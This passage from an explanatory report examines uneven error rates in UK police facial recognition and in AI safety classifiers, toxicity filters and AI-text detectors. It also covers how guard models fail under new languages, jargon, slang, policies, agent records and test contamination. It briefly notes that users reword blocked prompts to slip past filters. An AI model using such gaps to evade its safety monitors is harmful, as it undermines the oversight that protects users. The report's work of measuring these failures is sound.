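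One arrest shows how the two stages can fail together. A facial recognition system flagged a man named Choudhury as a possible suspect, and officers arrested him after assessing the images themselves, a step meant to protect him from the software's errors. Thames Valley Police later wrote to him that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. The force nevertheless concluded that it had not racially profiled him, because officers had made their own assessment.

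The Home Office had also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine these searches, and it published its findings in November 2026. Forces had carried out 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). About 590 searches a day therefore produced possible matches for someone to review. The 74% share is higher than the 56% before the 2024 threshold change, although the two figures may not cover the same systems.

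Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) reports that some investigators did not know that a result was only intelligence and required further inquiries before they acted on it. Others knew of a possible match but did not always look for enough supporting evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they acted inappropriately. The inspectors warned that this could lead to wrongful arrests. They did not find that officers generally ignored the rules, but the Home Office had presented the review as a safeguard for every search.

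Operators also uploaded blurred pictures and ones with several faces, which made the results less reliable. NPL's volunteers had posed for most of their photos, and the photographers had retaken any that were out of focus. NPL's error rates therefore do not cover some of the pictures police search with.

Poor records make it hard to tell how often the review fails. In November 2025, the police chiefs wrote that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. But the inspectors found that police do not always log their searches, as CaraComp notes, so someone could become a suspect without any record of why. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the review rarely fails when nobody can trace some of the arrests back to a search.

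The inspectors also criticized forces for keeping custody photos that they should have deleted. Such photos usually raise privacy complaints, but they also affect the number of false matches. Each new search could wrongly return anyone in the database, including people whose photos should no longer be there.

Ben Russell, the police chiefs' lead on facial recognition, responded that forces remained committed to using the technology responsibly and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its potential. Fussey pointed out that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny, yet some investigators had accepted the computer's suggestions without checking them.

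The inspectors also complained that no comprehensive law governs the technology, which leaves forces unsure what safeguards they need. The government had announced new legislation earlier that month. The legislation will include an independent watchdog to oversee how police use facial recognition and similar technologies, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

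## Do text safety classifiers also fail some groups more than others?

Researchers began documenting unequal errors in text classifiers at about the same time as in face analysis. Early studies found these errors in text containing words for minority groups, text in an American dialect, and essays by people writing in a second language.

### Words for minority groups

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues studied a classifier that scores comments for toxicity, meaning language rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. They had trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

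The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since about a tenth of all comments were toxic, more than half of the comments containing the word must have been toxic. The classifier had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

To measure the effect, the researchers inserted 51 identity terms into template sentences, producing 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. They used one threshold for all terms and compared each term's false positive rate with the overall rate. Then they retrained the classifier with 4,620 additional harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most affected terms. The differences in false positive rates shrank by 29% in total, while adding the same number of random passages did not reduce them. On ordinary comments, the area under the ROC curve barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959, so anyone tracking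 only that figure would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

Template sentences are artificial, so the result might not apply to what people actually write. For *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) therefore collected real online comments and had crowd workers mark which identities each one mentioned. The researchers still found biases, some of them subtle, in publicly available classifiers.

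### African American English

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowd workers had labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate whether it was in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them, or in "white-aligned" English.

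| Tweets | Accuracy | Tweets with another label that the classifier called offensive | Hateful or offensive tweets that it called harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% | 1.1% |
| White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% | 7.9% |
| All | 91.4% | 17.9% | 2.9% |

The classifier was more accurate on tweets in African American English, yet it was five times as likely to wrongly call a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect. Crowd workers had labeled nearly all of the tweets in the dialect offensive, so errors on the rest had little effect on overall accuracy. The classifier's total error rate for the dialect was 5.7%, and it wrongly called 46.3% of the tweets with another label offensive, so those tweets can have made up at most about 12% of the group. Someone comparing only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for speakers of the dialect.

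A second classifier, trained on about 100,000 other tweets, was almost equally accurate for both groups (81.4% and 82.7%). But it wrongly labeled 26.0% of tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of tweets in white-aligned English.

Some of the bias probably came from the people who labeled the training tweets. In a separate experiment, Sap and colleagues asked workers whether tweets could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". The share fell to 33.1% when the researchers pointed out the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the tweeter's likely race. Three-quarters of the workers were white. Some workers may also have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

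The problem extended beyond these two collections of tweets. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labeled tweets and found systematic racial bias in all five.

### Second-language writers and AI detectors

AI detectors try to recognize text written by a language model rather than harmful content, but a false positive can lead to an accusation of cheating. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on human-written essays. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of 91 TOEFL English test essays from a Chinese forum, but only 5.2% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. At least one detector flagged 89 of the TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them.

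The two groups also differed in age and probably in the topics they wrote about, but a second experiment changed only the wording of the essays. When the researchers had ChatGPT give the TOEFL essays a more native-sounding vocabulary, the false positive rate fell to 11.8%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, their rate rose to 56.7%. The researchers attribute this to many detectors' reliance on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. A limited vocabulary makes writing more predictable, so these detectors are more likely to classify it as machine-generated.

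Later results are mixed. Turnitin, which sells a detector, reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, its recommended minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) tested three types of detector on Czech and found no systematic bias. One detector flagged 8.7% of essays by learners of Czech and 6.2% of essays by native schoolchildren, a difference that could be due to chance. The learners' essays were less predictable than the native ones. Grammatical errors make text harder to predict, and Czech's complex word forms give writers many chances to make them. In English, a small vocabulary, which makes text easier to predict, seems to have a stronger effect than errors do. Using a newer language model, the researchers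 confirmed that the TOEFL essays were more predictable than the American ones.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native authors with versions that native-speaking editors had polished. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 AI-text detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing raised the rate from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT but lowered it from 16.7% to 7.6% for MAGE, so more fluent English does not always protect a writer from a false accusation of using AI. The study had no manuscripts by native authors, so it can't show whether non-native authors fare worse. One of the researchers works for the editing company.

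The 61% figure therefore describes how seven detectors from 2023, most of them built on the old language model GPT-2, performed on a small set of essays. As with face recognition, a school that uses a detector needs that product's error rates.

### Guard models in four languages

Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, tested 13 guards on 1,341 texts in Singlish, a creole spoken in Singapore that mixes English with Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. They also had a language model translate every text into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The content thus stayed the same and only the language changed. These are the F1 scores for six of the guards, in percent, with a cutoff of 0.5 for those that return a probability:

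| Guard | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 | 47.3 |
| DuoGuard | 42.3 | 58.2 | 36.2 | 43.5 | 45.0 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 | 21.5 |

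WildGuard averaged an F1 of 86.1% on English benchmarks. Its score was only a few points lower in Singlish, but it failed almost completely in Tamil. Its average over the four languages is close to DuoGuard's, although DuoGuard's scores are mediocre and similar in all four.

These F1 scores are a poor measure of false alarms. Since 76.6% of the texts are unsafe, a filter that flagged everything would score about 87%, slightly above the best score in the table. Very low scores are easier to interpret. WildGuard's 2.3% in Tamil means it caught only about 1% of the unsafe texts.

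Chua and colleagues also describe false alarms caused by local expressions. People in Singapore may say "jump down MRT track" when they are frustrated (the MRT is the city's rail system). Most of the guards treated this as a serious sign of self-harm.

The benchmark is deliberately hard, and harder for some guards than for others. About a fifth of the texts came from an automated search for inputs that five guards misclassified. Those guards, which include Bedrock and an older Llama Guard, may look worse as a result. Language models labeled the texts by majority vote, though they agreed substantially with human experts on a sample.

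Another drawback of translation is that it cannot add harms specific to the other culture. Tasawong and colleagues had native speakers from each country write or verify the texts for their benchmark of seven Southeast Asian languages, and they paired every text with an English version.

### Strong and weak categories of harm

Evaluators can also treat categories of harm as subgroups. The people at risk are then often the targets of the harm rather than the people who wrote the text. For example, a classifier that misses threats fails the people who receive them.

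*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guards on 79,331 English prompts, 54.7% of them unsafe. The table gives recall by category for four of the guards. The last row is calculated from each guard's overall recall and precision.

| | Qwen3Guard 4B | DuoGuard | EthicalEye | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 98.0% | 84.1% | 18.6% | 80.7% |
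| Suicide and self-harm | 97.7% | 88.4% | 41.6% | 81.5% |
| Hate speech | 89.2% | 64.2% | 48.3% | 32.8% |
| Sexual content | 89.1% | 63.9% | 77.5% | 29.7% |
| Health misinformation | 82.2% | 67.9% | 21.5% | 57.4% |
| Harassment | 77.8% | 76.1% | 89.5% | 18.6% |
| Profanity | 76.3% | 76.6% | 92.3% | 12.1% |
| Threats | 72.6% | 23.8% | 44.2% | 20.5% |
| **Overall recall** | 84.0% | 63.6% | 60.3% | 33.3% |
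| **Safe prompts wrongly flagged** | 46% | 24% | 36% | 11% |

DuoGuard and EthicalEye have similar average recall but almost opposite strengths. EthicalEye is the best of all 14 guards at catching harassment and profanity, but it misses more than half of the prompts about suicide and self-harm. DuoGuard catches 88% of those prompts. A counseling service that chose between them by average recall could easily pick the wrong one.

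Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. Qwen3Guard ranks first, though it wrongly flagged nearly half of the safe prompts. Those safe prompts all came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text, so this rate may not apply to ordinary chatbot requests.

The same source supplied 73% of the unsafe prompts, so it dominates the averages. Only 154 prompts came from StrongREJECT, a set of requests that chatbots should refuse. Qwen3Guard missed 45% of these, while the next four guards in the ranking each caught 100%. Yet these misses lowered Qwen3Guard's overall recall by less than 0.2 percentage points. Hu notes that most evaluations of language models as content moderators still report only aggregate accuracy on individual benchmarks, which would hide a failure of this kind.

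Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found differences just as large in *GUARDSET-X*, which tested 19 guards on more than 100,000 examples based on over 150 real policy documents. On examples based on Instagram's rules, the guards averaged an F1 of 71.5% for hate speech but 27.3% for identity misrepresentation. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of unsafe cybersecurity examples but only 3% of those based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

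An average can also rise while an important category gets worse. Between the first and fourth versions of Llama Guard, average F1 on the Instagram examples rose from 29.4% to 60.5%. Much of the gain came from categories that the first version had barely recognized, such as misinformation, which went from 4.5% to 69.2%. But F1 on hate speech fell from a peak of 77.7% in the third version to 73.4% in the fourth.

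### Hidden stratification

These comparisons are possible only if someone has labeled the subgroups. A classifier can also perform much worse on a subgroup that the test data does not identify, which is called hidden stratification. The overall results include the errors on that subgroup, but no table reports them separately.

Suppose a guard catches 95% of ordinary harmful prompts but only 20% of those written in a new slang, which make up 2% of all harmful prompts. Its overall recall is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 20% = 93.5%. In a test with 500 harmful prompts, the guard would miss about eight of the ten in slang and about 25 of the others. Someone who saw only the overall recall would have no reason to suspect that the guard misses four out of five harmful prompts in the slang.

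Reporting more categories helps only if the weakness is concentrated in some of them. If the slang appeared equally often in threats, harassment and hate speech, recall would fall by only 1.5 points in each, and no category would stand out.

Autistic writers may be one such group. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* reports anecdotal evidence that both people and AI detectors mistake autistic writing for machine text. Anecdotes can't establish an error rate, but the usual comparison of native and non-native writers could not reveal this problem. It would count autistic native speakers among all native speakers, whose average error rate could be low even if the rate for autistic writers were high.

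An evaluator can look for such groups by reading a classifier's errors and noting features they share. Some patterns will appear by chance if there are enough errors, so the evaluator then has to check a suspected pattern on new examples with and without the feature. For example, if a classifier missed eight harmful prompts in the same slang, the evaluator would have reason to write several hundred more prompts in it, half of them harmless, and measure how often the classifier misses the harmful ones and flags the harmless ones.

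Harsh and colleagues found that Llama Guard missed 18.9% of harm in categories they call explicit and 83.0% in those they call implicit, and they suggest that the classifier relies on keywords. But it caught only 12% of profanity, which doesn't fit that explanation well because swear words are obvious keywords. Its developer may never have intended it to block ordinary swearing.

### How far does the comparison with faces hold?

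Many false matches in face recognition occur because one group's scores are shifted upwards and the same threshold is applied to everyone. Text classifiers can have the same problem. Dixon and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary toxicity classifier that gives higher scores to all comments containing the word "short". The area under the ROC curve is 0.93 for comments containing "short", "average" or "tall" when each group is measured separately, but only 0.79 when all the comments are combined.

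The results for African American English fit this pattern, with more false alarms and fewer misses than for white-aligned English. The Tamil results might have a different cause. In the earlier example of a guard with normally distributed scores, harmless prompts averaged 0, harmful ones averaged 4, and a threshold of 2.33 gave 95% recall. If Tamil lowered every score by four units, recall would drop to 1%, but a threshold of −1.67 for Tamil would restore it to 95%. If the guard instead could not process Tamil and gave harmful prompts the same scores as harmless ones, recall would also be 1%, and no threshold would help. An operator could not distinguish these two cases from WildGuard's F1 score and would need the guard's scores, or at least both error rates at several thresholds.

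Text also differs from faces in ways that affect the argument.

**Authors' demographics are usually unknown.** NIST has records of sex and country of birth for many of its photos, but a comment rarely comes with its author's race or native language. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes such as dialect, and the choice affects the result. Sap and colleagues found that their first classifier was more than twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in African American English, but 1.5 times as likely if its author had identified as African American. (Both comparisons assume that the groups' tweets are equally offensive on average.) Many African Americans do not always write in the dialect, and some people who write in it are not African American, so its error rate is only indirect evidence of the error rate for African Americans.

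This makes unequal treatment harder to prove but sometimes easier to fix. Unlike most face-search systems, a chatbot can adjust to the case, for instance by detecting a prompt in Tamil and sending it to a classifier that handles Tamil well. Prompts from autistic writers can't be routed this way because the system has no information about who wrote them.

People disagree about what is harmful, so whether a tweet counts as offensive depends partly on whom the researchers ask. If crowd workers wrongly label harmless tweets in a dialect as offensive, a classifier that repeats their mistake is scored as correct. The 46.3% false positive rate for African American English could therefore understate the problem, and the 94.3% accuracy may partly measure agreement with biased labels. Face recognition is different because whether two photos show the same person is a fact, even if a database sometimes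 records it wrongly. AI detectors are closer to face recognition, since whether a person wrote an essay is also a fact.

Even a benchmark's labels can depend on a threshold. Harsh and colleagues labeled the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with scores from Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, and counted those above 0.5 as unsafe. With a cutoff of 0.3, 90.6% of all the benchmark's prompts would have counted as unsafe, and with a cutoff of 0.7, only 24.5%. The ranking of the best guards hardly changed, but Qwen3Guard's recall ranged from 71% to 92%. Sap and colleagues cite tests in which Perspective API had shown racial bias. If the scores in this benchmark still contain such a bias, a guard without it would lose points.

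Error rates also depend on whether borderline verdicts count as unsafe. Qwen3Guard's recall is 84.0% when its "controversial" verdicts count as unsafe and 46.8% when they count as safe, but the false positive rate also falls, from 46% to about 7%. A group whose harmless messages are often labeled controversial could therefore face many false alarms on one service and few on another that uses the same guard.

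**Operators have different policies.** A forum for adults may allow swearing that a children's game forbids, whereas "the same person" means the same thing at a border and in a bank. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, point out that legal standards, cultural norms and internal rules all affect which prompts are acceptable. Guards such as gpt-oss-safeguard can accommodate these differences because the operator supplies the policy.

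A guard therefore has no single set of group error rates that applies everywhere, whereas a face-recognition algorithm might have one at a fixed threshold on fixed photos. Llama Guard's 12% recall for profanity is a serious failure for the children's game but may not matter to the adult forum. If one group swears more in friendly conversation, a policy against swearing will also affect that group more, even if the guard makes no errors. A more accurate classifier would not remove that difference, so the operator would have to change the policy.

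## Why does performance fall outside the benchmark?

A safety classifier's error rates depend on the operator's policy, and they also change when the users, topics or formats do. Any difference between the cases used to test a classifier and the cases it handles in deployment is called a distribution shift. Depending on what has changed, the old test results may need a small correction or may be useless.

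### What can change after the test

Sometimes only the mix of cases changes. A smaller share of harmful prompts lowers precision, as in the chatbot example, and a different mix of harmful prompts can change recall. In the test by Harsh and colleagues, Qwen3Guard 4B caught 98.0% of prompts about violence and 72.6% of threats. On a service where four-fifths of the harmful prompts were about violence and the rest were threats, it would catch 92.9% of them. With the shares reversed, it would catch 77.7%. An operator who knows the new shares can calculate the new recall without running another test.

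An old test can't measure how a guard handles new kinds of input, because the test contains no such cases. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that guards built for general conversation are vulnerable to harmful content in specialized fields with their own jargon. A guard might recognize a request for a poison in everyday words but miss the same request in a chemist's vocabulary, and its results on everyday prompts would not reveal this.

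A new policy can change the correct verdict even when the prompts stay the same. Suppose an operator's new rules reverse the correct verdict for a tenth of all prompts. A guard that was 97% accurate under the old rules and keeps giving the same verdicts would be correct on only about 3% of those prompts, and its overall accuracy would drop to 87.6%.

People also change their wording in response to the filter. A nurse whose question about a fatal dose gets blocked may add an explanation and try again, and drug sellers on a forum may switch to a new slang word once the filter recognizes the old one. A fixed test set can't show this effect because its prompts don't change in response to the filter's decisions. Language also changes without any filter. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) lists gradual changes in usage and switching between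 languages as further reasons why future inputs may differ from current ones.

### Test items in the training data

A classifier can also perform worse in use than on the benchmark because its developer trained it on some of the test items, which is called contamination. Contamination differs from distribution shift because the test score is higher than the classifier's accuracy would be even on new cases like those in the test.

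*Baszta* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for Polish, describes an extreme example of overlap between training and test data. Of the 900 items in the public test set PL-Guard, 899 were also in the classifier's training data, as were 765 of the 900 items in a harder version. The developers had collected the test items for training because the annotations were careful and balanced, and they noticed the overlap only when they audited their sources. They excluded both test sets from their results.

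Partial overlap is harder to spot. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* compared candidate training rows with several held-out sets while building its training data, but an audit after training still found overlap with 21.3% of the prompts in the Aegis 2.0 test set, 3.2% in ToxicChat and 0.42% in OpenAI's moderation set. A guard that classified 80% of new prompts correctly but had memorized the right answer to every overlapping one would score 84.3% on a test set with 21.3% overlap, and almost 100% on one with PL-Guard's overlap.

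Checking the guard's own training data may not be enough, since most guards start from a general language model that someone else trained. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave such a model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, one problem from the programming test HumanEval. The model solved it, then wrote out the test's next problems in order. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, reproduced 9.1% of the test's items, including the reference answers. These results don't show that the models have also memorized safety tests, but a guard's developer can't easily rule that out.

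Overlap between training and test data does not prove that a score is inflated. *StepGuard* (2026) presents a guard for AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser). It retrained the guard without the training examples whose tools closely resembled those in the tests, and found no systematic drop in performance.

### Public prompts and newly written ones

Contamination and distribution shift can both produce a gap between public test prompts and new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, from November 2025, measured this gap on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that its author, Richard Young, wrote for the study. These are the results for six of the guards:

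| Guard | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |

The two columns measure slightly different things. About 800 of the public prompts were harmful and 500 harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new prompts were harmless. Accuracy on the new prompts is therefore close to recall, the share of harmful prompts caught. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly, so its recall was between 29% and 36%, depending on how many of the 10 harmless prompts it got right. The published totals imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts, so the different mix does not explain the drop.

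Chance doesn't explain it either. With 145 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for Qwen3Guard's 33.8% runs from about 26% to 42%, far below 91%.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, and Young considers it a possible choice where new attacks are likely. But a guard that guessed at random would score about 50% on both sets and show no drop, and one that flagged every prompt would score 93% on the new set. Because the new set has only 10 harmless prompts, it can't show whether a guard that did better on it recognized more harm or just flagged more prompts.

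Young suggests that the guards' training data may have included the public prompts, or that the guards may have adapted too closely to the prompts' style, but he acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination. He also wrote the new prompts himself and may have favored kinds he expected to succeed.

Some of the test requests count as harmful only under the study's rules. In one, a customer asks for a refund after the deadline because of a death in the family. Another asks which household chemicals people should never mix. A guard that lets these through may be following its own policy correctly, so part of the drop in performance probably reflects the difference between that policy and the study's rules.

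An evaluator could distinguish memorization from distribution shift with a third set of prompts, newly written but with the same style, topics and rules as the public ones. If a guard did much worse on this set than on the public prompts, memorization would be the likely cause. If it did equally well on both and failed only on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, the cause would be distribution shift.

### A self-harm detector in production

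Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, followed a classifier that detects self-harm content from its test into use. Its developers trained it on Reddit posts, taking the harmful examples from a forum about suicide and the harmless ones from a forum for teenagers. On a random tenth of the posts, which the developers had kept out of training, the classifier had 97.15% accuracy, 98.1% precision and 96.0% recall.

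The researchers then ran the detector on 20,000 prompts and answers from a company's internal language-model logs. Accuracy rose to 99.35%, but precision fell to 30.2% and recall to 36.0%. These rates imply that only 89 of the 20,000 texts were about self-harm. The detector found 32 of them, missed 57 and raised 74 false alarms. A filter that never flagged anything would have been 99.56% accurate.

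The detector's false positive rate was lower on the logs than in the test, 0.4% instead of 1.8%. Zhang and Ren, by contrast, describe detectors like this as almost unusable in practice because they refuse too many harmless requests. Most flags on the logs were still wrong because self-harm was so rare. If nothing else had changed, this rarity would have lowered precision to about 20%. It can't explain the misses, because recall doesn't depend on prevalence.

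The researchers tested two explanations. The first was that text written by a language model differs from what people write. When they had a model paraphrase the test posts, recall fell from 96.0% to 69.9%, while the false positive rate hardly changed. By a similarity measure, almost all the paraphrases kept their meaning. But one published paraphrase left out several sentences about loneliness, so lost content may explain some of the misses.

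The other explanation was that the detector had been trained on too few topics, since people ask language models about much more than suicide and teenage life. To test this, the researchers ran the detector on the logs, had people review what it flagged, and added some of the false alarms to the training data as a third class called "neutral". They also trained a two-class version in which the false alarms replaced the posts from the teenagers' forum. The counts in this table are calculated from the published rates.

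| Detector | Accuracy on Reddit posts | Self-harm texts found in the logs, out of 89 | False alarms in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.2% | 32 | 74 |
| Three classes | 96.6% | 83 | 18 |
| Two classes, with false alarms from the logs | 97.4% | 85 | 28 |

Both remedies helped a great deal. The three-class version found more than twice as many of the self-harm texts as the original detector and raised a quarter as many false alarms, but someone choosing by accuracy on the Reddit posts would have preferred the original.

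The new training examples came from the same logs as the test, which probably made the improvement look larger than it would be elsewhere. The researchers also kept only texts that all five annotators agreed on, so the test left out ambiguous ones. A separate set of 6,000 user-submitted questions offers some independent evidence, but only about eight of them concerned self-harm. The original detector caught one of these, and the three-class version caught all of them. It is unclear why adding harmless examples improved recall so much.

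The 97% accuracy on Reddit posts was misleading because the test posts were a random sample of the same collection as the training posts, with the same topics, style and criteria for labelling posts as harmful or harmless. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a team's account of a competition that included safety classification, reports a similar fall. A classifier that scored 0.834 on the team's validation data scored 0.448 on the competition's test data, which differed from the training data. The team did better by asking two simpler questions, whether the user's request was harmful and whether the model had refused it. Its final system combined the answers with other signals and reached an F1 of 0.66.

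### The same image under different rules

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how image classifiers handle changes in policy. An image of a naked body may be acceptable on a medical education site but not in a family app. The researchers combined 265 images with 28 policies to make 2,000 test cases, and gave the classifier the policy text together with the image. Almost every image was allowed in some cases and forbidden in others.

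To measure whether a classifier follows the policy, the researchers tested it on pairs of cases with the same image and type of risk but different right answers. The classifier gets a pair right only if it answers both cases correctly. The policy shift score is the share of pairs it gets right within each group of cases that have the same image and type of risk, averaged over all groups.

| Classifier | F1 | Policy shift score |
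|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6% | 1.6% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2% | 3.2% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 57.9% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1% |

Random guessing would get both answers right in about 25% of the pairs, more than any of the existing specialized guards managed. The guards did worse than chance because they tended to give the same verdict on an image whatever the policy, which makes exactly one of the two answers right. This failure doesn't show up in F1. If half the cases are forbidden, a guard that flags everything has an F1 of 67% and a policy shift score of zero.

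The researchers trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard, on matched pairs in which one policy allowed an image and another blocked it. Part of the training rewarded the model for scoring the blocked case higher than the allowed one. When they removed this part but kept the same training examples, average F1 fell from 76.9% to 59.2%.

The model still did worse with unfamiliar policies. Its F1 was 86.8% on the kinds of policy it had trained on and 67.0% on those held out of training. The held-out policies weren't necessarily harder, since Gemini's F1 rose from 67.0% on the first set to 74.2% on the second. An operator who writes a new policy should therefore test the guard with that policy, even if the guard accepts any policy text.

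Text guards also struggle with new rules. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) added a rule that an assistant must not agree to help with a harmful request, even if its answer contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, two guards that had not been trained on this rule had recall about 12 points lower for violations of it than for violations of familiar rules. WildGuard, which had been trained on it, caught 91%.

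The researchers closed most of this gap without retraining the guards. They trained a small add-on to predict from a guard's internal signals when its verdict was wrong, then reversed the verdicts that were probably wrong. Across three guards and two datasets, the add-on caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful cases that the guards had missed. The guards' internal signals therefore contained information about the new policy that was not reflected in their verdicts.

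### Agent records and other new formats

An agent may receive a harmless request and do something harmful several steps later, such as sending private data to a stranger. A guard then has to check a long record of messages and tool calls. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on such records and on a separate benchmark for detecting whether an agent's behavior violates a supplied policy.

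| Model | F1 on agent records | F1 on supplied policies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.3% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.8% | 4.3% |
| PolicyGuard-4B, trained on policy violations | 7.1% | 87.6% |
| AgentDoG-4B, trained on agent records | 71.1% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model | 66.5% | 81.8% |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4% | 64.8% |

Qwen3Guard 0.6B had an F1 of 85.2% on ordinary prompts from the WildGuard test set, but 9.8% on agent records. If nearly all its flags on the agent records were right, it caught about one harmful record in twenty. It was also badly calibrated on these records, with an expected calibration error of 49 points, so sending only uncertain cases to a person would not have caught most of its mistakes.

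UniGuard is a version of the same small model. The researchers rewrote each of 1,000 cases as a conversation, an agent record and a record of several agents working together, then trained the model to treat all versions of a case alike. F1 on agent records rose from 9.8% to 66.4%, the calibration error fell to about 8 points, and performance on ordinary prompts and answers hardly changed. Flagging everything would give about the same F1 if half the records were harmful, so the 66.4% is hard to interpret without a false positive rate. A language model generated the agent records used in training, and the researchers do not claim that UniGuard can handle new tools or new kinds of harm.

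Labeled examples of the new format can also improve an older guard. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) left Llama Guard 3 unchanged but trained additional classifiers on its internal signals, using examples of risks from AI agents. Recall rose from 52.5% to 94.1%.

### When classifiers transfer well

Performance doesn't always fall. Islam and Surdeanu trained their small guard model on the WildGuardMix dataset after removing all examples of four topics, then tested it on those topics.

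| Topic | F1 after training on all topics | F1 without the four topics |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| Copyright violations | 87.3% | 62.2% |

On three of the topics, the guard did about as well as if it had trained on them. A larger version did worse when the researchers moved it between datasets. This table gives its F1 for each combination of datasets.

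| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.5% | 79.0% | 70.0% |
| WildGuardMix | 81.6% | 87.7% | 61.7% |
| ToxicChat | 78.0% | 67.5% | 78.6% |

On each test set, the guard trained on the matching data did best, and the others scored 6 to 20 points lower. Performance therefore dropped more on a new dataset than on most new topics, even though the guards being compared had been trained on many of the same harms. This is probably because removing a topic from the training data leaves everything else the same, including where the prompts came from and how the annotators labeled them, while a new dataset changes all of these at once.

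Copyright may be an exception because a request for the full text of a novel doesn't sound dangerous. Recognizing the problem requires knowing the rule, so for a guard that wasn't trained on the topic, copyright is more like a change of policy than a new example of harm.

How well a classifier transfers to new data also depends on the language model it is built on. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) trained classifiers on models' internal signals in widely used languages, then tested them on two unfamiliar multilingual datasets with at most one example for calibration. The best classifier built on Gemma reached 93.3% and 90.2% balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful prompts caught and the share of harmless prompts let through. A classifier built on Llama reached only 76.5% and 71.3%.

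A guard will therefore probably work on a new topic if the format and the rules stay the same and the underlying model already distinguishes harmful from harmless content in that language. Good results on unseen topics are weak evidence that it can read agent records or follow a different policy.

### What an operator can measure after release

Nobody labels most of the inputs a deployed classifier receives. Leong points out that if a classifier's accuracy drops from 95% to 80%, no error message appears, and the operator may not find out for days or weeks.

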